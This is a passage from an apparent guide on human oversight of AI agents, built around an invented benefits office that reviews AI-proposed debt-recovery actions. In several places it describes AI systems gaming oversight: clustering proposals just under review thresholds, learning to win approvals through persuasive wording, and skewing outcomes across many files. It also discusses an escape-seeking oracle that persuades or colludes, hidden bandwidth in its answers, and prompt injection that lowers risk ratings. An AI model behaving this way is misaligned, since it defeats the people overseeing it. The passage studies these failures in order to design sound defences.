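Suppose the agent has n options, and the value of each to the principal is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Zero means no better than taking no action. The agent's ranking has nothing to do with these values. If the principal accepts only options worth at least t, the chance that all n fall short is tⁿ. When some qualify, the agent picks one for its own reasons, so its value to the principal is on average halfway between t and 1. The principal therefore expects

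(1 − tⁿ)(1 + t)/2

A higher t raises the average value of an accepted option but also makes it more likely that nothing qualifies.

| Options | No limit | Best threshold | Value with that threshold | Chance that nothing qualifies | Value if the principal could choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.593 | 11% | 0.667 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.585 | 0.738 | 7% | 0.833 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.725 | 0.828 | 4% | 0.909 |

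Without a limit, extra options don't benefit the principal, because the agent uses them to serve its own interests. With the best threshold, the principal gets nearly 90% of what it could get by choosing for itself, far above the guaranteed minimum of half.

A manager can easily set the threshold too high, though. With two options, any threshold above about 0.62 is worse than no limit, and with five options the same is true above about 0.86. For two options, even the threshold from the proof of one half is too high, at 0.71, and yields only 0.427. That threshold protects against the worst case, so a manager who knows the case is milder should not use it.

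The best threshold depends on n, the number of options the AI considered, so the office needs to know that number. Kleinberg and Kleinberg suggest that knowing it matters more than knowing how highly the agent rates its proposal. The office can fix the number in the software or log it for each file.

### When the assumptions fail

The principal must be able to verify the value of what the agent proposes. Bechtel and Dughmi defend this assumption with the example of a recruitment agency, which sends the firm a candidate's CV with its recommendation. If the principal cannot check anything, the agent can describe every option as worth more than t, and in the worked example the value falls back to 0.5.

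The benefits office is somewhere in between. Its software can verify that a deduction is 75 euros and leaves the claimant 875 to live on, but not that the deduction is good for her, which a reviewer can also misjudge. The office mostly limits the type and size of an action, which are stand-ins for its value. Hajiaghayi and Shin describe research on rules of this kind, which admit or exclude actions in advance without checking the value of the one proposed. Such rules cannot guarantee the principal any fixed share of what it would get by choosing for itself. If checking is possible but costs money, the agent may misreport whenever a check is unlikely. So the theory supports the office's limits only as far as the facts it can measure reflect what it cares about. A cap on deductions as a share of the claimant's disposable income would probably reflect that better than a cap in euros.

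The principal must also stick to its rule. Suppose the threshold is 1/3, and the agent reports that neither of its two options qualifies. If that is true, the options are worth 1/6 on average, which is better than nothing, so the principal is tempted to accept one anyway. Armstrong and Vickers warn about this temptation to renegotiate. If the agent can count on the principal to give in, it can hide an option that qualifies and hold out for one it prefers. If this always works, the threshold has no effect and the value is 0.5 again.

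Software that enforces the limits outside the model makes the office's commitment credible, but escalation can undo this. If managers usually approve the refused proposals that reach them, and the supplier later trains the AI on approvals, the AI will learn to make proposals that the software refuses and managers then approve. The office can avoid this by escalating the claimant's file without the refused proposal, so that the manager looks for a solution from scratch. The claimant who wants to repay 120 euros a month still gets her exception, and the AI is rewarded less for proposals over the cap.

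The worked example also assumes that the principal loses nothing more when no option qualifies. In a hospital, a patient could then go untreated. Suppose the principal loses 1 when no option qualifies, as much as the best option would gain. With two options, the threshold of 1/3 now yields 0.481, which is worse than having no limit. The best threshold drops to 0.155 and yields 0.540.

A good fallback has the opposite effect. If an officer can take over the file when no option qualifies and find a solution worth 0.4, the best threshold rises to 0.51 and yields 0.663. The office can then set tight limits on its AI, provided it has enough officers to handle the files returned to them.

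All these calculations rely on knowing how valuable the available options tend to be. Hajiaghayi and Shin point out that, with a single agent and without this knowledge, no rule can guarantee a fixed share of the best option's value. They describe methods for learning a good rule from repeated decisions, including when agents plan ahead. An office with a new AI should therefore treat its first limits as guesses and revise them.

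Asking several agents for proposals can also help. In a theoretical model where only the agent whose proposal wins gains anything, competition benefits the principal. How much it helps depends on what the agents know and how alike they are. Two copies of one AI model trained for the same goal would probably help an office little, since both are likely to propose the same steep deduction.

### When the AI narrows the person's choices

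The wildfire game, in which players may put out only the burning tiles that the AI allows, is the reverse case, because there the AI limits the person. Straitouri and colleagues let the player take an action a only if

q(a) + W ≥ q(best) − ε

where q is the AI's score on a scale from 0 to 1, W is the small random boost and ε is the margin. If three burning tiles score 1, 0.93 and 0.80, then leaving the boost aside, the player may choose between two of them at ε = 0.1 and among all three at ε = 0.25.

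While the player puts out one tile, the other fires may spread to neighbouring tiles. A tile burns out on its own after three steps. The score is the number of healthy tiles left when the fire is over. The AI is a neural network that estimates how well each choice will turn out.

With ε near 0.1, the 1,600 participants did about 30% better than people without help and over 2% better than the AI alone. The reward is roughly minus the number of tiles lost, so a 30% improvement means losing about 30% fewer tiles.

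The random boost ensures that a small change in ε can cause only a limited change in average reward. Straitouri and colleagues use this to find the best ε with fewer games. Their algorithm tries the midpoint of each range of values, discards ranges that do clearly worse, and splits the remaining ones in half. For the same number of games, it came closer to the best value than an evenly spaced search.

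Some of this success is expected from the setup. Since ε = 0 gives roughly the AI's result and ε = 1 gives the unaided player's, the best ε can hardly do worse than either on average. But a value in between beat both, so the players must have added something that the AI lacked.

But the finding does not show that players could oversee the AI that drew up their choices. The player and the AI were both trying to save the forest, whereas the difficulty in delegated choice comes from an agent with a different aim. The researchers also tuned ε for this AI. If an update made the AI underrate fires along one edge of the map, the same ε would grey out the tiles the player needed, and he could see them burning but not select them. A test of oversight would give players an AI with this kind of fault and measure how often they noticed and corrected it.

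In the benefits office, if ε were 0.1 and the AI scored a deduction at 1 and instalments at 0.7 (invented scores), the reviewer could not choose instalments, whatever he had read in the file. The office could still use the AI's scores to sort his menu, but it should not use them to stop him from choosing permitted actions.

### Leaving options off the menu

An AI can also steer a decision without locking anything, by not mentioning an option. In a variation on the earlier example with five options worth between 0 and 1, the AI shows some of them to a reviewer, who judges each one correctly and picks the best. The table gives the expected value of his choice, first when the AI's ranking is unrelated to his and then when it is the exact reverse.

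| Options shown, out of five | AI's ranking unrelated to the reviewer's | AI's ranking the reverse of the reviewer's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.667 |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.833 |

With an unrelated ranking, two or three options give the reviewer most of the benefit of seeing all five. If the ranking is reversed, choosing from three options does no better than drawing one at random, even though the reviewer compares the three perfectly. The decision record would still show that a careful reviewer chose the best of several alternatives.

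To know which column applies, somebody has to find out what the AI left off the menu. The menu's length and the reviewer's skill are not enough to tell. Armstrong and Vickers consider a principal that can inspect every option the agent reveals, so the agent can hide options but cannot lie about them. If the principal knows that exactly two options exist, it can demand to see both and take the better one. This fails if the number of options is uncertain, or if the agent can make up extra ones, as when a firm invents a second merger slightly worse than the one it wants.

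The benefits office is in a better position than the regulator because it knows that there are four kinds of action: a waiver, an instalment plan, a deduction and a fraud referral. Its software, which already runs the tests for the permitted set, can require the AI to fill in an option of each kind or state which test rules it out, and can check that statement. The AI then cannot leave out the waiver just because it ranks waivers last.

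The AI can still fill in an entry badly, for example by offering instalments of 95 euros, which pass every test but look no easier on the claimant than the deduction listed beside them. The four entries then contain only one serious proposal. The reviewer needs to be able to change the amount and have the software test his version, as he did when he set the claimant's instalments at 45 euros. For a more open-ended task, such as drafting a contract, nobody can list all the options in advance, and proving that one is missing is much harder.

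### Many small choices

A fixed menu also usefully limits how much an AI can communicate. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, discuss an "oracle", an AI that can affect the world only by answering questions. They deliberately assume that it is extremely capable and wants to escape human control. The danger is that it writes an answer that persuades or tricks people into releasing it.

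One of their remedies is the low-bandwidth oracle, which can only pick an answer from a fixed list. At the extreme, the list contains only "yes" and "no", and either word is very unlikely to secure the AI's release. For longer answers, the designers would estimate the length of the shortest message that could do harm and allow only shorter ones.

Information theory measures such limits in bits. A choice among m answers conveys at most log₂ m bits, so one choice among the office's four actions conveys at most 2. But the office handles 2,000 proposals a month (an invented figure), and 2,000 such choices can convey up to 4,000 bits, enough for about 500 characters of plain text. If the AI may also pick any whole amount from 1 to 100 euros, each proposal can carry another 6.6 bits, more than the choice of action itself. A single paragraph of free-text explanation can carry as much as all 2,000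 of the month's choices of action.

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that individually safe answers can be unsafe in combination. In their example, designers believe that messages of up to 5 bits are harmless but want an answer to a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half and another for the second. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before they ask for the second. Otherwise the two oracles may cooperate, each giving a harmless half of a harmful message. A single oracle's reward must likewise depend only on its next answer, because an oracle rewarded over many questions has a reason to plan a sequence of answers.

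A benefits office should worry more about its AI favouring one action across many files than about it hiding messages in repayment plans, which is unlikely. Suppose that a deduction and an instalment plan are equally defensible in 300 of the month's files, and the AI proposes the deduction in 280 of them. Every proposal is within the limits, and a reviewer who sees one file at a time has no reason to object, but the office has in effect adopted a harsh policy that none of its managers chose. To catch this, a manager has to compare the totals for each action from month to month. The supplier should also avoid rewarding the AI for the total amount recovered in a month, because its reward would then depend on all the files together.

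Rewarding each file separately leaves one problem that Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe. A prediction can come true because people act on it, as when a forecast that a share will rise leads investors to buy it. If the office rewards its AI for predicting which claimants will fall behind with their payments, the AI can improve its record by proposing deductions large enough to make them fall behind.

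## Which proposals a person should review

The limits in the benefits office still let through 2,000 proposals a month, too many for its staff to study one by one. (All the office's figures are invented.) Some hardly need review. If the AI wrongly waives a 40-euro debt, the office loses 40 euros, but a wrongful fraud referral can make someone lose their job. AWS warns in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, its guidance for companies building agents on its cloud, that sending every action to a person produces "rubber-stamp approvals". The office therefore has to decide which proposals a person should review, and when.

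### Four kinds of review

| Kind of review | If the reviewer does nothing | Proposals it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Approval beforehand | The action waits | Severe, hard to undo, or of a new kind |
| Timed veto | The action goes ahead at the deadline | Costly if wrong, but easy to cancel before the deadline |
| Sampled review afterwards | The action has already happened | Minor and correctable, but numerous enough for mistakes to add up |
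| Automated checks alone | The action has already happened | Familiar, and trivial even if wrong |

Five criteria determine whether a person should review a proposal. Severity is how much harm the action does if it is wrong, and reversibility is how much of that harm the office can undo. Uncertainty is doubt about the individual case, such as when a file gives two different figures for the claimant's income. Novelty is how unfamiliar the type of case is, such as in the first month of recoveries from a new benefit. Time to react is the time between the AI's proposal and the start of any harm.

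Whether a person should review a proposal before the AI acts depends on both how urgent the action is and whether it can be undone. A bank's agent that freezes a card during a suspected theft can't wait for a person, but the bank can unfreeze the card an hour later, so the agent may act first. If an action is both urgent and irreversible, reviewing it beforehand takes too long and reviewing it afterwards can't undo it. The organisation then has to rely on tight limits or keep the action away from the AI.

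In the benefits office, fraud referrals need approval beforehand. Deductions could go to a timed veto, because the first payment is always at least 14 days away and the office can refund it. But a timed veto is a poor choice for a claimant with rent arrears, who could lose her flat if the reviewer is on holiday and misses the deadline. A veto also saves no working time if the reviewer reads every file before the deadline. It only keeps a backlog from delaying deductions, which matters little when the office can easily wait another week for its money.

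### When review pays for itself

For proposals that the office may choose not to review, a simple sum helps. Review a class of proposals if

p × L × c > r + (1 − p) × f × g

Here p is the chance that a proposal is harmful, L is the loss if it goes ahead, and c is the catch rate (the share of harmful proposals that the reviewer stops). The cost of one review is r, the false rejection rate (the share of good proposals that the reviewer stops) is f, and the loss from each false rejection is g.

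Suppose 2% of proposals are harmful and each harmful one costs 3,000 euros. A review costs 8 euros, and the reviewer refuses 3% of good proposals at a loss of 200 euros each. If the reviewer stops a share c of the harmful proposals, the expected saving per review is 0.02 × 3,000 × c = 60c euros. The expected cost per review is 8 + 0.98 × 0.03 × 200 = 13.88 euros. Review pays only if c exceeds 13.88/60, or about 23%. In a month with 40 harmful proposals, the reviewer has to stop at least 10 for review to pay.

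Refusing good proposals accounts for over 40% of that expense, though it is never included in the budget for reviewers. If a nervous reviewer refuses 10% of good proposals, the necessary catch rate rises to 46%.

The averages also hide large differences between the office's four actions. The table splits the same 2,000 proposals and total loss of 120,000 euros by action.

| Action | Proposals a month | Harmful | Loss from each harmful one | Catch rate at which review pays |
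|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver | 500 | 5 | €200 | Never |
| Instalments | 1,000 | 10 | €400 | Never |
| Deduction | 400 | 15 | €3,000 | 12% |
| Fraud referral | 100 | 10 | €7,000 | 2% |

Deductions and fraud referrals account for a quarter of the proposals and 96% of the losses. Reviewing every waiver costs more than the losses it could prevent, even if the reviewer catches every error.

The calculation requires an estimate of p, which the office won't have for a new kind of proposal. Suppose it starts recovering overpayments of a new benefit by deduction, with the same costs as before and a reviewer who catches half of the harmful proposals. Review is then worth its cost if more than about 0.93% of the proposals are harmful. If the reviewer has found nothing wrong in n files, the office can be 95% confident that the share he would catch is below roughly 3/n. Because he catches only half,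 the true share of harmful proposals is below roughly 6/n. He would therefore have to check about 650 files without finding a harmful proposal before the office could drop the review on this basis.

Sampling keeps the estimates current for classes that nobody reads in full. If 1% of the month's 1,000 instalment plans are harmful, a random sample of 50 will contain none of the harmful plans about 60% of the time, so sampling does very little to protect individual claimants. But if an update to the AI raised the harmful share to 5%, a sample of 50 would include at least one harmful plan more than 90% of the time, though the reviewer would still have to recognise it.

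### What to keep out of the sum

The office chooses the value of L, but much of the loss falls on other people, such as the claimant who lost her flat. If the office counts only its own costs, it might put a wrong deduction at 200 euros in refunds and staff time. With 2% of proposals harmful, the left side is at most 4 euros, which is less than a review costs, so the office would conclude that it should never review a proposal.

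Even when L is set honestly, it allows the office to trade one person's wrongful fraud referral against savings on a hundred other files. Such trades are acceptable for small sums of money, but a right protects a person against them. The office also can't skip review because it is too expensive when the law requires a person to decide.

Irreversible harm also poses a problem because the office may discover too late that its estimates were wrong. If it underestimates how often instalment plans are too steep, it finds out from the sample and refunds people, but if it underestimates how often fraud referrals are unfounded, the investigators have already called the employers by the time it finds out.

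The office should therefore assign these proposals to human approval before it calculates anything, and use the calculation only for the rest. A low catch rate in the protected classes is a reason to fix the review or stop the AI from proposing the action, not to let the proposals through unread.

### How many reviews the staff can do

At 12 minutes each, 2,000 reviews take 400 hours a month. Reviewing only the 400 deductions and 100 fraud referrals, at 30 minutes each, takes 250 hours. Each reviewer has 125 hours a month for this work, so the office needs more than three reviewers for the first arrangement and two for the second. The sample of 50 instalment plans adds 10 hours at 12 minutes each.

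Reading fewer files for longer is also cheaper. A review costs 8 euros for 12 minutes and 20 euros for 30, so the monthly bill falls from 16,000 to 10,000 euros. The office gains more from the shorter list even if the extra 18 minutes don't raise the catch rate, which would be surprising. With a catch rate of 50% in both arrangements, it gains 44,650 euros a month from reading the 500 files and 32,240 from reading everything, after subtracting the cost of review and of good proposals refused.

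If the office assigns all 2,000 files to two people anyway, each file gets seven and a half minutes. The catch rate will probably fall, including for the fraud referrals, so the formula understates the downside of adding a class to the queue. Two reviewers with exactly 250 hours of work also have no slack, so a busy week leaves a backlog they can't clear. The office needs to leave some of their time unassigned, or decide in advance which class it will stop reading when the queue grows.

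Software can shorten the queue before people review it. AWS recommends an automated first pass that removes clear policy violations and leaves the ambiguous cases to people. In the benefits office, the tests for the permitted set already do this.

Reviewers are a real expense in industry too. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece in The Business Times by an employee of the database company MongoDB, says McKinsey "found" that oversight makes up 70 to 75% of a banking agent's variable running costs. The original, McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*, is more cautious. It gives that figure for an agent that does a customer-service task in banking, says computing charges for the model are "frequently" 20 to 25%, and presents its observations as what the consultancy's experience so far suggests.

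That is a consultancy's impression of one kind of task, and it covers only variable costs. A high share also doesn't show that a bank reviews too much. If the model cost nothing to run, oversight could account for nearly all of the variable costs even if people read few files.

### Letting software do the sorting

The AI that made a proposal should not also apply the criteria for whether a person reviews it, because an AI that is wrong about a claimant's income may be equally wrong about whether the case is routine. AWS recommends that fixed rules make the final decision, since prompt injection could cause a language model to mark a request as low-risk. The rules can use both the type of action and current conditions, such as an unusual number of requests. A model may add its own assessment if fixed rules check it afterwards.

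Under fixed rules, an AI can learn to avoid review. If deductions below 50 euros a month skip review and the supplier trains the AI to get proposals through quickly, it will propose many deductions of 49 euros. The office should check for clusters of proposals just under a threshold and send a small random sample of them to a reviewer.

Singapore's central bank and financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), published a design for this kind of sorting in finance on 3 July 2026. It developed the design, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), with banks and technology companies. According to *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*, a summary by the law firm network Rajah & Tann Asia, SAFR places a checkpoint between every decision an agent makes and its execution. The agent must state what it intends to do, why, and on what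 evidence, in a single structured record.

The checkpoint first verifies that the proposal comes from a registered agent, and nothing else happens until it has. A "disposition engine" then compares the action with the institution's rulebook, which draws on regulation, internal policy, product rules and the customer's own mandate. As Fintech News Singapore describes it, the checks cover the agent's authority and the institution's risk thresholds as well. The engine then chooses one of four outcomes:

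- deny, which stops the action
- escalate, which sends it to a person
- auto-execute, which lets it proceed
- observe, which lets it proceed but flags it for monitoring

A tamper-evident log records each decision. "Escalate" corresponds to approval beforehand, and "observe" is close to review afterwards. None of the four decisions is a timed veto, so an action that needs a person's answer does not go ahead merely because nobody responds.

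An institution can build the declaration into its agents or install a gateway that intercepts the requests existing agents send to other systems. The gateway is easier for a bank that bought its agent from another company. SAFR provides a mechanism for escalating payments to a person, but the bank configures the rulebook and decides which payments to escalate. It still needs something like the criteria and the sum above to make that decision.

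SAFR is not binding. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) says that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect. Tan's *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading* (2026) reports that MAS has since released an open-source version for experiments. In a later speech, MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, said that agents with more discretion and impact need stronger controls (The Straits Times, *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*). He also announced a common protocol that would let a bank see whom an agent represents and what authority it has.

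### Approving a plan or each step

Many agents carry out a series of steps, and a person can approve the whole plan at the start or each step as it comes. Suppose the benefits office's AI plans to correct a claimant's recorded rent, send her a notice, wait 28 days and then start a deduction. As in the earlier case of the misread letter, a reviewer who sees only one step at a time can miss that the deduction depends on the changed rent.

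The decision rule can also give the wrong answer when the office applies it to single steps. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each with a 0.2% chance of causing a loss of 3,000 euros, and a reviewer catches half of the harmful ones. Reviewing one step saves 3 euros on average and costs about 14 euros, so the office would review none of them. But if the steps fail independently, the whole plan has a 2% chance of harm, and reviewing it once saves about 30 euros on average and still costs about 14.

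But a plan describes only the steps an agent proposes based on the facts it has at the start. The claimant may answer the notice by saying she has lost her job, or the agent may do something that wasn't in the plan. Step approval catches both, but with many more interruptions.

Developers who use coding agents have to choose every day which proposals to review. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 of these developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All had some experience with agents that plan and act on their own, and 12 used them daily. The researchers asked what the developers did before, during and after an agent's run, then grouped the answers into themes.

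Dhanorkar and colleagues found four forms of oversight. Developers set limits and standing instructions in advance, worked out plans with the agent, watched it run, and reviewed the result. They talked most about the final review and rarely watched an agent at work. The researchers suspect this is because the developers had already broken the work into small tasks, which the agent finished quickly. Correcting an agent halfway was also unreliable, and one developer described having to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

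Several developers then treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done. One said of the steps in between, "I don't care what it does". Others took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed the agent's summaries, or trusted the agent in programming languages they didn't know. When asking for a correction, developers felt they had to review everything again, because the agent might have changed other parts. This gives them a reason to settle matters in the plan, before the agent writes any code.

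The developers also sorted their work by how serious a mistake would be. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration.

The study describes well how experienced people cope, but the researchers did not measure how many mistakes got past them. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at the researchers' own company, and all delegated fairly small tasks. An office whose agent works alone for days should not copy the participants' habit of skipping the steps.

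Most offices would probably do best to have a reviewer approve the plan and software enforce it. The benefits office can issue a single-action permission for each step. The finance chiefs in PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* do something similar, tying each approval to the exact amount, recipient and account. The software would return the file to the reviewer if the agent tried anything else, or if the claimant's income changed during the 28 days. The reviewer would also separately approve any step that can't be undone. IMDA, Singapore's agency for the digital economy, similarly recommends defining significant checkpoints within an agent's workflow to counter automation bias.

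A standing approval extends one decision to future cases that fit a pattern. The reviewer might, for example, allow the AI to set up any instalment plan of up to 30 euros a month that the claimant has asked for. AWS advises tying such approvals to a specific command, set of values or resource, keeping them revocable, and excluding high-risk actions or asking for confirmation again at intervals. An approval for "all instalment plans" would let half of the office's proposals through without review.

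## How to review a proposed option

In the benefits office, every fraud referral waits for a person's approval. The reviewer first forms a provisional view from the case file, then confirms that the proposal is within the limits and checks the evidence against the original records. He compares the proposal with the best alternative and with doing nothing, and considers the worst that could happen, whether anyone could undo it, and which options the menu leaves out. Then he approves, changes, rejects or escalates the proposal and gives a reason.

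In this example, a man started a part-time job in March, but the office kept paying him the full rate until June, so he now owes 1,200 euros. (All facts and figures about the office are still invented.) The AI proposes a fraud referral because payroll data show wages from March and it found no report of the job in his file.

### Judge the file before seeing the proposal

The screen first shows the reviewer the man's file without the AI's proposal. The reviewer finds the payroll data, the list of payments, and an entry for a scanned document that arrived two days after the job began. He selects "instalments" as his provisional view, marks himself as unsure, and notes that he wants to read the scan. The software shows the proposal next to his answer only after he has recorded this.

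The order matters because people who see an answer tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue, both independently and with an AI's advice. In a statistical model of their final answers, the expert's own estimate had a weight of 0.57 and the AI's 0.41. Under time pressure, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48. Experts moved towards the AI's number whether it was better or worse than their own, so having one's own view may weaken anchoring but does not prevent it.

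A "cognitive forcing function" is a design feature that makes people think before they accept an answer. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs serve this purpose. Buçinca and colleagues applied it to AI advice in 2021. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting people from manipulation by chatbots, reports that withholding the AI's answer or requiring a person to commit to a judgement first reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. That finding comes from tasks with a single decision. The paper also cites a study in which three forcing functions did not reduce bias among 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They worked especially badly for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

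In *DOCUEVAL*, Zhang, Lu and Zhu (2025) built the "judge first" rule into a tool for evaluating documents such as grant proposals. Reviewers must finish their own evaluation before they see the AI's, and the tool then shows the two side by side and highlights the differences. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the tool on one academic paper but did not test it with reviewers, so they showed that the design is feasible but not that it catches more errors.

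On this evidence, having the reviewer judge first is a sensible precaution for fraud referrals, though not a guarantee. It also lets the office see what the reviewer would have done without the AI.

### Check the limits, then the evidence

The software has already tested the proposal against the limits, so the reviewer doesn't need to redo the arithmetic. He does need to see which fact each test used. For this man, every test passes, including the one that requires the AI to search the file for a report of the job. But the screen also shows that the search covered only typed text, and the scan is a handwritten letter. If the screen showed only a green tick, the reviewer would not know that the search had not covered the letter.

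He opens the letter. In it, the man reports his new job and says he will work ten hours a week. His wages suggest about fifteen. So the AI was wrong that the man never reported the job, but the difference in hours still needs an explanation.

The AI's own explanation would not have helped, because it would have repeated that the file contained no report. *AI Watchdog* cites evidence that explanations can make people accept even incorrect recommendations. Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task without it. The screen should therefore make checking easy by linking every claim to the page that supports it. For each criterion, DOCUEVAL gives the reasoning, excerpts from the document and the relevant policy clause. No excerpt can support a claim that something is missing, so the screen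 should also list the documents the AI could not read.

The content of an explanation also matters. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) tested SHAP, a common method that shows how much each input contributed to a model's answer, in an experiment on predicting house prices. SHAP alone tended to anchor people more on the AI's prediction, while a variant designed to highlight information that complements the person's own did not increase anchoring. For the benefits office, "I could not read one document" is probably more useful than a chart of how much each payroll figure counted.

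Stated confidence needs similar care. Suppose the AI gives a 90% chance of fraud, but investigators confirmed fraud in only 60 of the last 100 referrals with that figure. The screen should then show 60%. If the office has no such record, it should leave the number out, because a high figure may discourage the reviewer from checking for mistakes. Even an accurate figure doesn't identify which fact is doubtful, and the reviewer should see it only after recording his own view.

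He also shouldn't have to check every fact with equal care. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran workshops in which experts had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check them all and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's typical errors or checking borderline grades. In the man's file, the decision depends on whether he reported the job and what he said about his hours, so the screen should put the evidence on those points first.

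### Compare it with other options and with doing nothing

The reviewer now compares the referral with instalments, a deduction and a waiver. The screen gives the same facts about each option and lists the options in the same order in every file. Putting the AI's choice at the top could itself act as a recommendation. This is an inference from the research on anchoring, since none of these experiments tested the order of options.

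Doing nothing belongs on the list too. The office corrected the man's payments in June, so his debt isn't growing, and waiting a month would do very little harm.

A longer list of options gives the reviewer a better chance of finding a good one, but it also makes him more likely to overrate the one he picks. An option can rank first because it is good or because he has overrated it, and usually both are partly true. The chosen option therefore tends to turn out worse than he expected, which decision analysts call the "optimizer's curse".

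To see how large it is, write the score he gives an option as S = V + E, where V is its real value and E is his error. Suppose both follow a bell curve around zero and are independent, with standard deviations σ_V and σ_E. An option with score S is then worth, on average,

S × σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_E²)

If his errors are as large as the real differences between options, this is half the score. Values in the table are in standard deviations of V, with zero as the average option.

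| Options compared | How good the best-looking one seems | How good it is on average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 1.64 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 2.64 | 1.32 |

Twenty options are still better than five, and the highest-scoring one is still the best choice if the reviewer judges all of them equally well. But he overrates it by 1.32 standard deviations, compared with 0.82 for the best-looking of five. Overrating an option can lead him to act when he should do nothing. Suppose one standard deviation is worth 100 euros, the average option is worth nothing, and carrying out any option costs 100 euros. The best-looking of five seems worth 164 euros but is worth 82 on average, so the office would lose money by carrying it out.

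The ranking can also be wrong when he knows more about some options than others. Suppose he scores an instalment plan at 2.0 and the fraud referral at 2.5. If his errors about instalments are half as large as the real spread, the formula reduces the plan's score by a fifth, to 1.6. If his errors about referrals are as large as the spread, it halves the referral's score to 1.25, which makes the plan the better choice. The large reduction for a fraud referral is justified because its value depends on what the man intended, which nobody can tell from payroll data.

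### When the AI learns what gets approved

The formula assumes that the reviewer's errors are random, but an AI trained on his approvals can learn which errors work in its favour. Suppose it drafts twenty descriptions of the same referral, and his reaction to the wording varies with a standard deviation of 1. The most persuasive description will make the referral look 1.87 standard deviations better than an average description would. Halving the score does not correct this, because the whole gain is error.

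*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a cycle that could weaken human review over time. A tired reviewer quickly approves fluent proposals, and the developer counts those approvals as successes and trains the AI on them. The AI then produces more confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which makes careful review even less likely. This is a position paper and does not measure the cycle in a working system, but it cites evidence that users prefer agreeable models.

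The benefits office should not let its supplier reward the AI for getting its referrals approved. Rewards could instead depend on later results, such as whether investigators confirmed the fraud, although the office would need another way to judge rejected referrals. The office could also require the AI to fill in a fixed form instead of writing its own case for the referral. The AI could then choose which facts to include but could not change the tone.

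### Consider the worst outcome and the missing option

If the office wrongly refers the man, he could lose his job, and the office cannot undo that. If the office asks him about his hours and he lies, it loses a few weeks. For each option, the screen should show the worst plausible outcome, who would suffer it, and the last date the office can cancel it.

The options don't include asking him about his hours, because that doesn't recover any money. The reviewer can choose "none of these", but the screen should also let the reviewer enter a different option and see the AI's assumptions. Here, the AI assumed that a report missing from the typed text was missing altogether.

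In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested a prompt of this kind with 214 people reviewing an AI's plans for writing tasks. One group answered a question about the plan's hidden assumptions before they could review the AI's draft. A second considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. The question about assumptions reduced overreliance most and did not increase mental effort.

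Participants thought the question about changing a step was more helpful, though it worked less well. Asking both questions may have been ineffective or even harmful. So an office should test prompts before adding them, rather than choose them by asking staff which they like. Writing tasks are very different from fraud referrals, but the more effective question suits both. Mitchell and colleagues independently recommend a nearly identical question for high-stakes decisions: "what assumption does this approval rest on?"

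### Decide and give a reason

The reviewer rejects the referral, chooses "none of these" for now, and asks the man to explain his hours. As the reason, the reviewer writes, "Letter of 5 March reports the job. Hours differ from payroll, so I have asked him why." If the man's hours rose later and he forgot to say so, an instalment plan may suit him. If the office caused the whole overpayment, a waiver may be fairer. The debt of 1,200 euros is above the reviewer's limit for waivers, so the reviewer would then escalate the file to a manager.

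Good experimental evidence supports requiring reviewers to give a reason for each decision. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) reports an experiment in a university data science course. Students wrote a short research proposal, and an AI suggested eight changes to it. The researchers had deliberately made some suggestions bad. One cited an invented theory with invented references, and another recommended irrelevant data. Some students only accepted or rejected each suggestion, while others also had to write why.

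Among the 129 students in this comparison, those who had to write reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% for the others. They also accepted slightly more of the sound suggestions, 86% compared with 81%. Writing reasons therefore made students better at telling sound suggestions from flawed ones. If it had only made them more suspicious, they would have accepted fewer sound suggestions too.

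The students still accepted two in five of the flawed suggestions, and many of their reasons were superficial, so a text box where reviewers can just enter "looks fine" is not enough. The benefits office could require each reason to cite a document or a fact in the file, although Tao and colleagues did not test that. The students had to justify acceptances as well as rejections. The office should copy this rule, because requiring reasons only for rejections would give tired reviewers another motive to approve.

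Tao and colleagues also point out that many AI writing tools end a long list of suggestions by offering to apply them all, so accepting everything takes one click while choosing among them takes many. A review screen should therefore have no "approve all" button.

### The objection that this takes too long

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add "strategic friction", meaning steps that make a person think before or while an agent acts. The person would first record their own view, decide whether to see the AI's answer, answer a probing question when the stakes are high, and explicitly verify consequential actions. They also want employers to rotate staff, enforce breaks, and have people regularly do the work without AI, because they believe long use of AI erodes the skills reviewers need.

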